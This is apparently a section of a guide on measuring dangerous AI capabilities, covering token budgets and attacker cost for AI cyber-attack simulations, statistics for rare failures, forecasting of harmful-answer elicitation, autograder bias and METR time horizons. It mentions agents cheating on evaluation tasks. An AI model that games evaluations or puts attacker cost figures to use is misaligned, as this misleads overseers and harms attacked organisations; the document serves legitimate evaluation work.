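A second simulation gives clearer evidence that the newer version was better. The first version never completed "Cooling Tower", an attack on an industrial control system, while the newer one completed it in three of ten attempts. The first version got stuck in the network's ordinary office systems, so its failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. Both versions had the same public name, so an evaluator should record exactly which one the developer supplied.

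### Give the agent enough computing

AISI saw gains of up to 59% on its simulated networks between 10 million and 100 million tokens, with no plateau. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so at 10 million AISI would have recorded no completed attacks, even by the model that later succeeded in six of ten runs.

McFadyen and colleagues, who work mainly at AISI, looked more closely at five models' results on The Last Ones. Three were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, levelled off at a low score, apparently because it couldn't get any further. The newer version of Mythos Preview levelled off at a high average, short of full completion. The finding that performance keeps rising with budget therefore held for most of these models but not all.

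More computing helps with some tasks much more than others. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, McFadyen and colleagues found that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores by about 12 percentage points on average. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, going from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added only 0.3 points. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work. An agent can run an exploit and see at once whether it works, but it can't check medical advice that way.

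Readers often can't tell whether a published score reflects the strongest performance a model can give. McFadyen and colleagues found that 42 of 61 published sources reporting results on the benchmarks they studied didn't give a token limit. A low score from one of those 42 could mean that the model was weak or that it ran out of tokens.

### Decide how many attempts to allow

An evaluator can use the same token budget for one long run or several short ones. For The Last Ones, ten runs of 10 million tokens would be worse than one run of 100 million, because no model finished with only 10 million. Short attempts work better when a task needs a lucky idea more than sustained effort. On HealthBench, dividing the budget among ten attempts and counting the best one raised the average score from 0.50 to 0.78. The newest models gained less from splitting the budget on most tests, and on FrontierMath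 some did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

Scoring a model on its best attempt makes sense only if the user could tell which attempt was best. A hacker knows an attack has worked when the stolen data arrives, but a beginner with ten different laboratory protocols may not know which one is correct. In that case, the best of the ten scores would overstate how much the model helps.

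If an agent completes an attack 5% of the time, the chance that 50 independent attempts all fail is 0.95^50, or about 8%. An attacker who can try 50 times therefore has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

The expected cost per success is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. AISI paid roughly $85 for a run of 100 million tokens with Claude Opus 4.6. At a 5% success rate, an attacker would need 20 such runs on average, which would cost about $1,700. The non-expert attacker that Goemans and colleagues describe has $1,000, enough for 11 runs and about a 43% chance of at least one success. Reporting only the 5% success rate per attempt would make this attacker seem much less dangerous.

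To calculate the figure from real tests, evaluators divide the total cost of all attempts, including failures, by the number of successes. The security company Irregular proposed this measure, and AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* shows that the cost per success usually falls and then rises as the token limit increases. Almost every run ends too early to succeed when the limit is very low, and when it is very high, the extra money goes mostly to runs in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake. The numbers below are invented and assume that each run uses its full budget.

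| Token limit | Cost per run | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | $25.50 | 1% | $2,550 |
| 60 million | $51 | 4% | $1,275 |
| 100 million | $85 | 5% | $1,700 |

AISI suggests choosing the budget with the lowest cost per success. This works well for estimating what an attack would cost a cost-conscious criminal, but it can miss some of what the model can do. About 8% of AISI's shorter hacking tasks were solvable only with more than 10 million tokens, and a well-funded attacker wouldn't stop at that budget. If the model never succeeds, the evaluator can't calculate a cost per success and should report the cost of the failed attempts instead.

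### Check whether the attempts are independent

The 92% figure assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose instead that the agent can succeed only at companies with a particular flaw, that one company in ten has it, and that the agent succeeds half the time at those companies. Its average success rate is still 5%, but 50 attempts on one randomly chosen company have only about a 10% chance of success, because nine companies in ten don't have the flaw. An attacker who doesn't care which company he robs can bring the chance back to about 92% by trying 50 different companies once each.

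Defenders can also make later attempts depend on earlier ones. A failed attack may set off an alarm, and the company may then block the intruder or repair the flaw. The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so its success rates don't reflect these responses. An attacker can also learn from failures and give the agent notes from earlier attempts, which could make later ones more likely to succeed. The evaluator therefore needs to say whether the repeated attempts were on the same target and whether each started afresh.

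### Treat a rising score as a lower bound

If performance is still rising when a test ends, the score is a lower bound, because some of the runs that hit the limit would probably have succeeded with more time. In AISI's hacking tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. If that pattern continued, a model that solves 20% of tasks at 25 million tokens and 25% at 50 million would solve 30% at 100 million and 35% at 200 million. The evaluator shouldn't report those projections as measurements, but also shouldn't write that the model can solve only 25% of the tasks.

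A lower bound can show that a model has crossed a capability threshold, but it can show that the model is below one only for a stated budget and harness.

A flat curve is better evidence of a limit, but only for the setup tested. The agent may have stopped improving because the harness limits its number of turns, because its summaries lose information, or because it lacks a tool. McFadyen and colleagues kept their harness deliberately simple and say that their results are conservative for this reason. An evaluator should try at least one substantially different harness before treating a flat curve as the model's limit.

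Testing at high budgets is expensive mainly because evaluators need many tasks and several runs of each. In AISI's shorter tests, which had a limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost only about $10. To save money, AISI has released optstop, a tool that ends testing on a task once the estimate is precise or stable enough and continues where uncertainty is high. AISI is also developing ways to predict high-budget results from cheaper runs.

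### How much elicitation is realistic

Some critics may object that a test exaggerates the danger if it provides unlimited money, expert engineers and a version of the model without refusals, because no attacker has all of these. The objection has some merit. OpenAI warns that a safeguard test with too large a budget could make a problem seem more likely or more severe than it is. A developer might then withhold a useful model because of an attack that nobody could afford.

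Evaluators can address this by reporting results over a range of budgets and comparing those budgets with the means of the attackers in the threat model. The results then show what different attackers could do, from a beginner with little money to a state. Evaluators should also not give the agent anything the attacker wouldn't have, such as the location of the flaw. Within those limits, generous elicitation is reasonable because once one attacker finds a good harness, they can share it with people who could never have built it.

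Costs also fall quickly. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, got as far in The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released less than seven months earlier. A full run cost an estimated $46, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.5. A low cost per run does not by itself make a model dangerous, since DeepSeek V4-Pro cost only $1.19 per run but did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Still, any claim that an attack is too expensive for criminals should include a date and a plan for retesting.

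The simulated network creates the more serious risk of exaggeration, because AISI's agents begin with access that a real attacker would have to obtain, and no one tries to stop them. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access, and says it can't be sure about well-defended ones. A smaller token budget would not correct for the missing defenders and would make it harder to tell what the model can do, so AISI is instead building simulations with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks.

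## Put numbers on uncertainty when tests are few and harms are rare

One version of Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in three of ten runs and the other in six, but ten more runs of each would probably have given different counts. Statisticians call this variation sampling error and express it with a range called a confidence interval. If the test were repeated many times and a range calculated each time, a stated share of those ranges, usually 95%, would contain the true rate.

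### Put an interval around a small result

The usual method for calculating a 95% confidence interval assumes that the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. For a success rate p over n runs, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of p. With three successes in ten runs, this gives about 2% to 58%. With none in ten, it gives 0% to 0%, which would mean the agent could never succeed, though ten failures can't prove that.

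*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) tested this method and several others on 80,000 simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 results each. In the smallest ones, only two kinds of interval contained the true rate as often as they should. One was the Bayesian credible interval, which starts from an assumption about the rate and updates it with the data. The other was the Wilson interval, which is easy to calculate by hand:

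(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. With three successes in ten, p is 0.3 and z²/n is 0.384.

1. The midpoint is (0.3 + 0.192)/1.384, or 0.356.
2. The expression under the square root is 0.021 + 0.0096, or 0.0306, and its root is 0.175.
3. Multiplying by 1.96 and dividing by 1.384 gives a half-width of 0.248.

The interval is therefore about 11% to 60%. The same steps for six in ten give about 31% to 83%.

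Two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the results is real, so testing the difference directly is better. The two versions had nine successes between them in 20 runs. Assigning those successes to the runs at random would give one version at least three more than the other about 37% of the time, so the results don't establish that the newer version was better at this attack. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 40 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At $85 a run, that would cost about $3,400 per version.

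### Count the tasks as well as the runs

Ten runs on The Last Ones are evidence about one simulated network, and adding more runs would not change that. A claim about company networks in general needs evidence from many different tasks. When a test repeats each task, however, the results are not all independent, because an agent that has solved a task once is more likely to solve it again.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the tasks in a test as a sample from a much larger set that the evaluator could have used. The standard error of the average score is then the square root of (V + W/K)/n, where V is the variance in difficulty between tasks, W is the variance in the model's results between runs of the same task, K is the number of runs per task and n is the number of tasks. Extra runs reduce only the part of the error that comes from W.

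In one of Miller's examples, success rates on the tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. An evaluator who runs 20 such tasks ten times each has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. If she treats her 200 results as independent, she will calculate 3.5 points and report an interval half as wide as it should be. She could have got a standard error of 3.5 points with the same number of runs by running 200 different tasks once each.

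Tasks can also come in families, such as five hacking challenges built around the same software flaw. Clustered standard errors account for the way results within a family can rise and fall together. The evaluator multiplies each result's distance from the average by the distance of every other result in the same family. She then adds up the products, divides by n² and adds the total to the ordinary variance. If results in a family do tend to move together, the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error three times the ordinary one. On another reading test, RACE-H, it was only 10% larger, so evaluators have to calculate the correction for each test. The method also works poorly with only a handful of families, which is all that many agent tests have.

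Comparing two models on the same tasks is more precise because the same tasks tend to be hard for both. If their scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, analysing the difference task by task halves the variance. By Miller's sample-size formula, an evaluator would still need about 730 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference if the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. *evalci* (2026), which describes free software for these calculations, notes that a model's score can change between two runs of a test by more than the reported gap between two models.

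Hierarchical models are useful when each task has only a few runs. They treat the success rates within a family of tasks as different but related, and estimate them all together. Suppose the rates in a family average 30%, and the fitted model gives that average as much weight as ten runs. A task with no successes in five runs then gets an estimate of 3/15, or 20%. After 50 runs without a success, the estimate falls to 3/60, or 5%. AISI's HiBayES framework fits such models to evaluation results. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) used it to check whether ending a 2,000-trial evaluation early would change the conclusions, and pooled the results to settle comparisons that were inconclusive on their own.

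Pooling can obscure an exceptional task, which in safety work may be the one that matters. In the same example, a task that the agent solved five times out of five would get an estimate of 53%. Evaluators should publish the raw counts next to the pooled estimates so that readers can spot such a task.

### Bound a failure that never appeared

When a test finds no failures, the evaluator can still work out how common failures might be. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance that n independent trials all pass is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives almost exactly 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%.

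| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 60,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

A developer who finds no failures in 500 trials can't rule out, at 95% confidence, a failure rate of about 0.6%, or 6,000 failures in a million uses. If one of the 500 trials fails, that upper bound rises to about 0.95%.

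The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that the grader notices every failure, and that the trials resemble deployment. If the 500 trials were 50 prompts run ten times each, they might provide little more information than 50 trials, and the bound could be close to 6%. If the grader misses half of all failures, the bound doubles to 1.2%.

Resemblance to deployment is the hardest of the three to achieve. If a dangerous situation comes up once in 1,000 uses, 500 randomly chosen trials will miss it about 60% of the time. It is better to run all 500 trials in that situation. If there are no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate there is 0.6%, or about six failures per million uses overall, provided the evaluator knows how often the situation arises. This calculation doesn't apply to attackers, who pick the inputs most likely to work. Yu and colleagues recommend calling a benchmark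 result an "observed frequency" rather than a probability, so that readers don't mistake it for the rate in real use.

### Forecast failures too rare to see

The rule of three uses only whether each trial failed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) also measures how close each trial came to failing, by estimating every query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer will show the unwanted behaviour. A model that refuses a query 9,999 times in 10,000 would pass almost any ordinary test using that query, but the query's elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000.

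Much of the risk in deployment comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. Extreme value theory, which engineers use to estimate the size of rare floods, describes how the highest values grow as a sample gets larger. To apply it, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, and extend the line to rarer queries.

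Suppose, as a made-up example, that the riskiest query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-a-thousand chance. The exponent halves from −6 to −3 when these chances are written as powers of ten. On a straight line, it halves again with every tenfold increase in queries, so the riskiest query in 10,000 would have about a 3% chance and the riskiest in 100,000 about 18%. An evaluator who asked each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen no harmful answers.

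To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated queries asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the highest probability they measured among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, because some misses were very large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous mistake, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

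Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which researchers can calculate directly if they can see the model's probabilities for each word. Measuring harmful answers in general takes repeated sampling. In a smaller test of this kind on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of attempts.

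The method fits a line to only ten points, so a different sample of queries can shift the line considerably, and the forecasts come without uncertainty estimates. Jones and colleagues checked them only up to 1,000 times the size of the original test, while popular systems handle billions of queries. They also assumed that queries in deployment come from the same source as those in the test, so the forecast would not cover a new kind of attack. They tested only Anthropic's models, and only on single answers or multiple-choice questions. Long agent tasks would cost far more to test. At $85 a run, running each of 100 tasks 100 times would cost $850,000.

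### Measure the grader's errors

All these calculations assume that the scores are correct. Scoring free text takes judgement, and evaluators often use an autograder for this, a language model that scores other models' answers.

Even a good autograder can badly distort the measured rate of a rare harm. Suppose 1% of 10,000 answers are harmful, and the autograder catches 90% of those but flags 2% of the harmless ones. It will flag 90 harmful answers and 198 harmless ones, for a measured rate of 2.9%. The 95% interval is about 2.6% to 3.2%, which excludes the true rate. Testing more answers would narrow the interval but not correct the error.

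In this case, people could review all 288 flagged answers and remove the false alarms. The ten harmful answers the autograder missed are harder to find because they are scattered among more than 9,700 others. People could better estimate how many it misses by giving it answers that experts already know to be harmful and counting how many it catches.

When the behaviour is more common, the evaluator can have people score a random sample of the same answers, then use the average difference between their scores and the autograder's to correct the overall result. The interval then has to be wider to reflect the uncertainty in the correction. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents software that makes this kind of correction, and describes running statistics on raw autograder scores as the status quo.

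An autograder may also favour certain answers, such as longer ones or those from its own developer's models. AISI's *Skewed Score* (2025) offers a statistical framework for assessing autograders. Evaluators can look for such biases by having people and the autograder score the same answers, then estimating how the score depends on the grader, the length of the answer and the model that wrote it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, ask developers to state whether they compared their autograder with human graders or other autograders.

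### Check how the test conditions move the score

The grader is only one of the conditions that affect a safety score. Gringras (2026) measured several of them together in *Safety Under Scaffolding*. He gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4, questions from four safety benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, refusing the right requests, and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with whatever the user thinks). The models answered directly and through three harnesses. The first had the model reason in a loop with simple tools. The second added a critic to review the answer. The third, called map-reduce, split the question into parts for separate calls and combined the results. Gringras registered his hypotheses before collecting data and analysed 60,112 answers.

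Models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when they answered directly. The loop and the critic each lowered this rate by 0.8 percentage points. Both differences were statistically significant but within the two-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for practical equivalence. Map-reduce lowered the rate by 7.3 points, with a 95% interval of 6.4 to 8.1.

That drop doesn't necessarily mean the models became less safe. Three of the four benchmarks were multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually left out the answer options when it passed on the parts of a question. When Gringras put the options back for five models on a subset of 200 questions, four of them recovered 40% to 91% of what they had lost, while Llama 4 recovered nothing.

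He ran a separate experiment with 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The open-ended versions raised the measured safety score by about 5 points on bias, 6 on truthfulness and 20 on sycophancy. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and an autograder scored the rest, so these gaps reflect both the format and any autograder errors.

The choice of grader could also change the conclusions. An earlier version of the paper identified refusals by keywords. When Gringras compared the keyword results with those from the autograder he had originally planned to use, four of his five exploratory findings turned out to be artefacts, exaggerated or in need of revision. One reversed direction, from a drop of 14.2 points to a rise of 3.6. In another part of the project, a bug in the scoring program created a false gap of 48 points. He found the bug by reading the answers next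 to their scores.

Gringras built his test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models he was testing. Leaving that model out reduced the map-reduce effect to 5.6 points. He calls for an independent team to repeat the work with software built using a different model. The study also covers only everyday safety properties, so it can't show whether tests of hacking or weapons knowledge are equally sensitive to format.

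### A precise estimate can answer the wrong question

The 7.3-point drop is precise, but it could easily mislead a company choosing a model. Opus 4.6 lost 15.5 points under map-reduce, while Llama 4 gained 0.9. On sycophancy alone, the average across models barely moved, even though Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8. The overall figure also depends on the mix of benchmarks, since map-reduce lowered truthfulness scores by 19 points but raised scores for refusing the right requests by 8. Gringras estimated the reliability of a single combined safety score at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an interval from 0 to 0.88. The interval is wide because the study covered only six models and four benchmarks, despite collecting tens of thousands of answers.

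The same problem would arise if AISI ran The Last Ones 1,000 times. With 400 successes, the interval would be about 37% to 43%. If active defenders would cut the agent's success rate to 10%, that narrow interval would still be far from the rate at a well-defended company. A confidence interval covers only the uncertainty from a limited sample, and more runs of the same test can't correct for missing defenders, a poor harness or a model that performed below its ability. Once the interval is narrow enough for the decision, the evaluator should spend the remaining budget on a different network, a different harness or a check of the grader.

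## Measure a capability that is still rising

Even a precise score goes out of date, because the developer may replace the model within months. The test also goes out of date if it saturates, meaning that the best models solve nearly all of its tasks and a stronger model has little room to score higher.

METR's suite of software tasks shows how quickly a test can saturate. On 29 January 2026, METR released an expanded version with 228 tasks, up from 170. Thirty-one of them would take a skilled person eight hours or more, up from 14. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026), which announced the release, acknowledged that the latest models failed relatively few of the tasks, and METR's February 2026 progress report described the suite as nearly saturated. On 8 May, 99 days after the release, METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page with its public chart,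 warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

### Calculate a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the version with a 50% success rate. METR calculates it in four steps.

1. Time people on the tasks. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one success in an hour and another in four hours give a length of two hours. If it has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks.
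2. Run the model. METR chooses a harness on a small separate set of tasks, then runs the agent six times on each task in the main set. Reviewers look for cheating and check that the agent had enough tokens. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks. The original study used about eight runs per task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.
3. Fit a logistic curve, P = 1/(1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t))). Here P is the chance of success, t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon. The slope b sets how fast success falls each time the task length doubles.
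4. Read off the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the shorter length at which it crosses 80%.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's older suite. These two figures give the slope, b. The first is 10.7 times the second, or 3.42 doublings. At 80% success, 3.42 times b must equal ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.386, so b is about 0.4.

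The curve for Opus 4.5 has a shallow slope. In the first version of the original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), 80% horizons were only about five times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies a steeper slope of about 0.6. The Opus 4.5 curve predicts 72% success on one-hour tasks and 43% on eight-hour tasks. When success falls this slowly, small errors in the success rates change the estimated horizon a lot. If the rates near the middle were five percentage points higher, the 50% horizon would be about 40% longer. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 ran from under 2 hours to 21 hours.

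The horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean the agent has an even chance on every task of that length. An attacker gains nothing by retrying a task the agent always fails, so an evaluator with a specific attack in mind should look at results on the tasks most like it.

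### Use the curve only where there are tasks

Finding the 99% horizon for Opus 4.5 means replacing 1.386 with ln(0.99/0.01), which is 4.595. Dividing by the slope gives 11.3 doublings, and halving 4 hours 49 minutes that many times leaves about 7 seconds. Taken literally, this result means the model would be 99% reliable only on tasks as short as reading a sentence.

Nobody has observed such a limit. The figure comes from extrapolating a two-parameter curve far beyond the success rates it was fitted to. The figure is also very sensitive to faulty tasks. If the scoring program wrongly rejects 2% of correct answers, no model can reach 99% at any length. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks. By the rule of three, showing 99% reliability at one length takes about 300 different tasks without a failure, more than METR has in its suite.

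The curve is just as unreliable at low success rates. It puts the 5% horizon of Opus 4.5 at about 740 hours, more than 40 times the longest task in the older suite. Low success rates matter when attackers can try repeatedly, but an evaluator has to measure them on long tasks rather than infer them from the curve.

### Estimate the doubling time

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The estimate depends on the starting year and the version of the suite.

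| Trend measured since | Doubling time, older suite | Doubling time, expanded suite | Growth per year, expanded suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The later starting years give shorter doubling times because progress has sped up, but those estimates also use fewer models. The interval for the trend since 2023 is 107 to 161 days on the expanded suite. METR gives no interval for the trend since 2024. The two figures for 2019 agree partly because METR didn't retest the oldest models and used their old estimates in both columns.

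Changing the tasks also made the trend steeper, although the models stayed the same. On the expanded suite, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimates for newer models rose, by 55% for GPT-5 and by 11% for Opus 4.5, to 5 hours 20 minutes. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It also switched to different testing software, which changed the estimates on the original tasks from 122 to 164 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 94 to 78 minutes for OpenAI's o3, though both changes were within the margins of error.

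In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less. The doubling times in the table predate the correction, so they may be slightly too short. With a four-month doubling time, a 20% cut equals more than a month of progress. METR (2026) warns in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* that such modelling choices matter more as the suite saturates.

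The choice of success rate affects the trend less than it affects the horizon itself. METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months. That is longer than the 89-day estimate, but the two estimates also cover different models and dates.

### Say when the model has outgrown the test

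METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and reported a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks in its suite were that long, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. With so few long tasks, one more success or failure could shift the estimate by many hours, so METR gives no precise figures above 16 hours. The suite could still show that a much more capable model was better than existing ones, but not by how much.

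This result is a lower bound, so it can show that the model has passed a four-hour threshold, for example, but not that it is below a 40-hour one.

METR's log for the chart listed no new measurements between May and the middle of August. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, its estimate ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counted cheating, and it considered none of the figures robust. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks. One was to train a small language model as fast as possible under constraints, and another was to assess a set of conceptual arguments. METR had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5.

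On 20 November METR published results from a new set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and some are more open-ended, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker where a task required judgement. For instance, METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

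### Compare the trend with other measures

AISI calculates a similar time horizon for hacking. In its first trends report, in December 2025, it estimated that this horizon doubled roughly every eight months. By May 2026, AISI had found that the horizon was doubling faster and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. Its test suite is narrow. A low fixed token limit also makes progress look slower than it is, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. Reports of a doubling time for hacking should therefore state the token limit used.

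The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Some models have taken both easy and hard tests, which lets Epoch place those tests on the same scale, so the index can keep rising after the easy ones saturate. In September 2026, Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The technology writer Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that each doubling of METR's 80% horizon has corresponded to about five points on the index. Together, these figures imply that the horizon doubles roughly every four months.

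This supports METR's trend less than it seems to. The rate of five points per doubling comes from models that METR has measured, and nobody can check whether it holds for models too capable for METR's suite to measure. A combined score is also a poor measure of any particular danger, since a model could gain several points by getting better at mathematics without getting better at hacking.

### Weigh the criticisms of time horizons

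Researchers, engineers and businesspeople have shared METR's chart widely, often to suggest that AI will soon replace many knowledge workers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are unrealistic. METR accepts much of this. Its tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions and produce results a program can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole rather than by automatic checks. The tasks also come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons.

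The human times are uncertain too. The expanded suite has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. Its contractors are new to each task, as a freelancer would be, so METR thinks its times are probably too long for an expert who already knows the project. Naam cites estimates that such an expert could be up to ten times faster. Counting only successful attempts may make the times too short, since people who would have needed much longer may have given up.

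If all the human times were ten times too long, the horizons would be too, but the doubling time wouldn't change. With a doubling every four months, models would reach any given horizon about 13 months later than the chart suggests. That delay would help a developer preparing safeguards, but it wouldn't justify ignoring the trend.

Naam's more serious criticism is that the gap between tests and real work is growing. He calculates from company data that AI agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks. The task lengths estimated from Epoch's index are 33 and 41 times as long.

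OpenAI's own figures are more mixed. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to each month's two results, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths, gives a 50% horizon that rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon barely moves, from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are rough because two points fix the curve completely and the 80% figures lie well outside them. They do suggest that Naam is right about work that has to be reliable, but not about long tasks, which matter more to an attacker who can retry.

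Success also depends heavily on the kind of work, which an average time horizon would not show. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

### Build harder tests before the old ones fail

An evaluator can respond to saturation by adding longer tasks and keeping them private, but longer tasks cost more. Timing three people on a 100-hour task takes 300 hours, or $30,000 at $100 an hour, and some of them may fail. Ten such tasks would cost $300,000 before any model attempted one. Open-ended tasks add the cost of expert graders, who may disagree.

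Forecasts can help evaluators decide when to start. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 with a horizon of 5.3 hours on the expanded suite. A year of growth at the three rates in the table would take the best models to about 19, 37 or 92 hours. Naam reports that Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, used an Anthropic index to estimate that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. His estimate is close to the middle forecast but doesn't confirm it, because it is also an extrapolation.

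Any of these rates could change, so a forecast should give a range and a date on which someone will check it. Progress would speed up if AI systems took over more of the research. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Even the slowest of the three forecasts had Opus 4.5's successors passing 16 hours within a year, which was enough warning to start on longer tasks.

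### Leave a margin below the threshold

A developer who waits until a test shows that a model has reached a capability threshold may act too late, since a stronger model could arrive before the next test. With a safety margin, the developer has to act at a lower level. If the time between tests is T and the capability doubles every D, that level is the threshold divided by 2^(T/D).

Suppose the threshold is a 50% horizon of 40 hours and the developer tests every six months. With a four-month doubling time, the action level is 40/2^1.5, or about 14 hours. With a doubling time of 89 days, it is under 10 hours. The developer should compare the action level with the top of the interval, not the central estimate. For Opus 4.5 on the expanded suite, the interval reached about 12 hours. The model would pass with the four-month doubling time and fail with the 89-day one, so the developer and the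 evaluator need to agree on the doubling time before they see the result.

The margin should also allow for improvements to the harness, the software around the model. If outsiders could double the horizon by improving it, the action level halves again, to 7 hours in the slower case. The action level also has to be low enough for the test to measure. A level of 30 hours would have been useless with METR's expanded suite, which couldn't reliably distinguish 20 hours from 40.

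A developer can restrict access to its own model, but within about half a year an attacker may be able to download an open-weight model that is similarly good at hacking. AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

### Test early enough to matter

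Results go out of date while evaluators write them up. If the horizon doubles every four months, the best models' horizon grows by a factor of 2^(1.4/4), or about 1.3, during a six-week delay. METR's result for Mythos Preview took at least five weeks to go from testing in March to the public chart in May. The factor of 1.3 is an average for the frontier, which advances in jumps as new models arrive, and it shouldn't be used to adjust the tested model's result, since that model hasn't changed. A report should give both the test date and the publication date.

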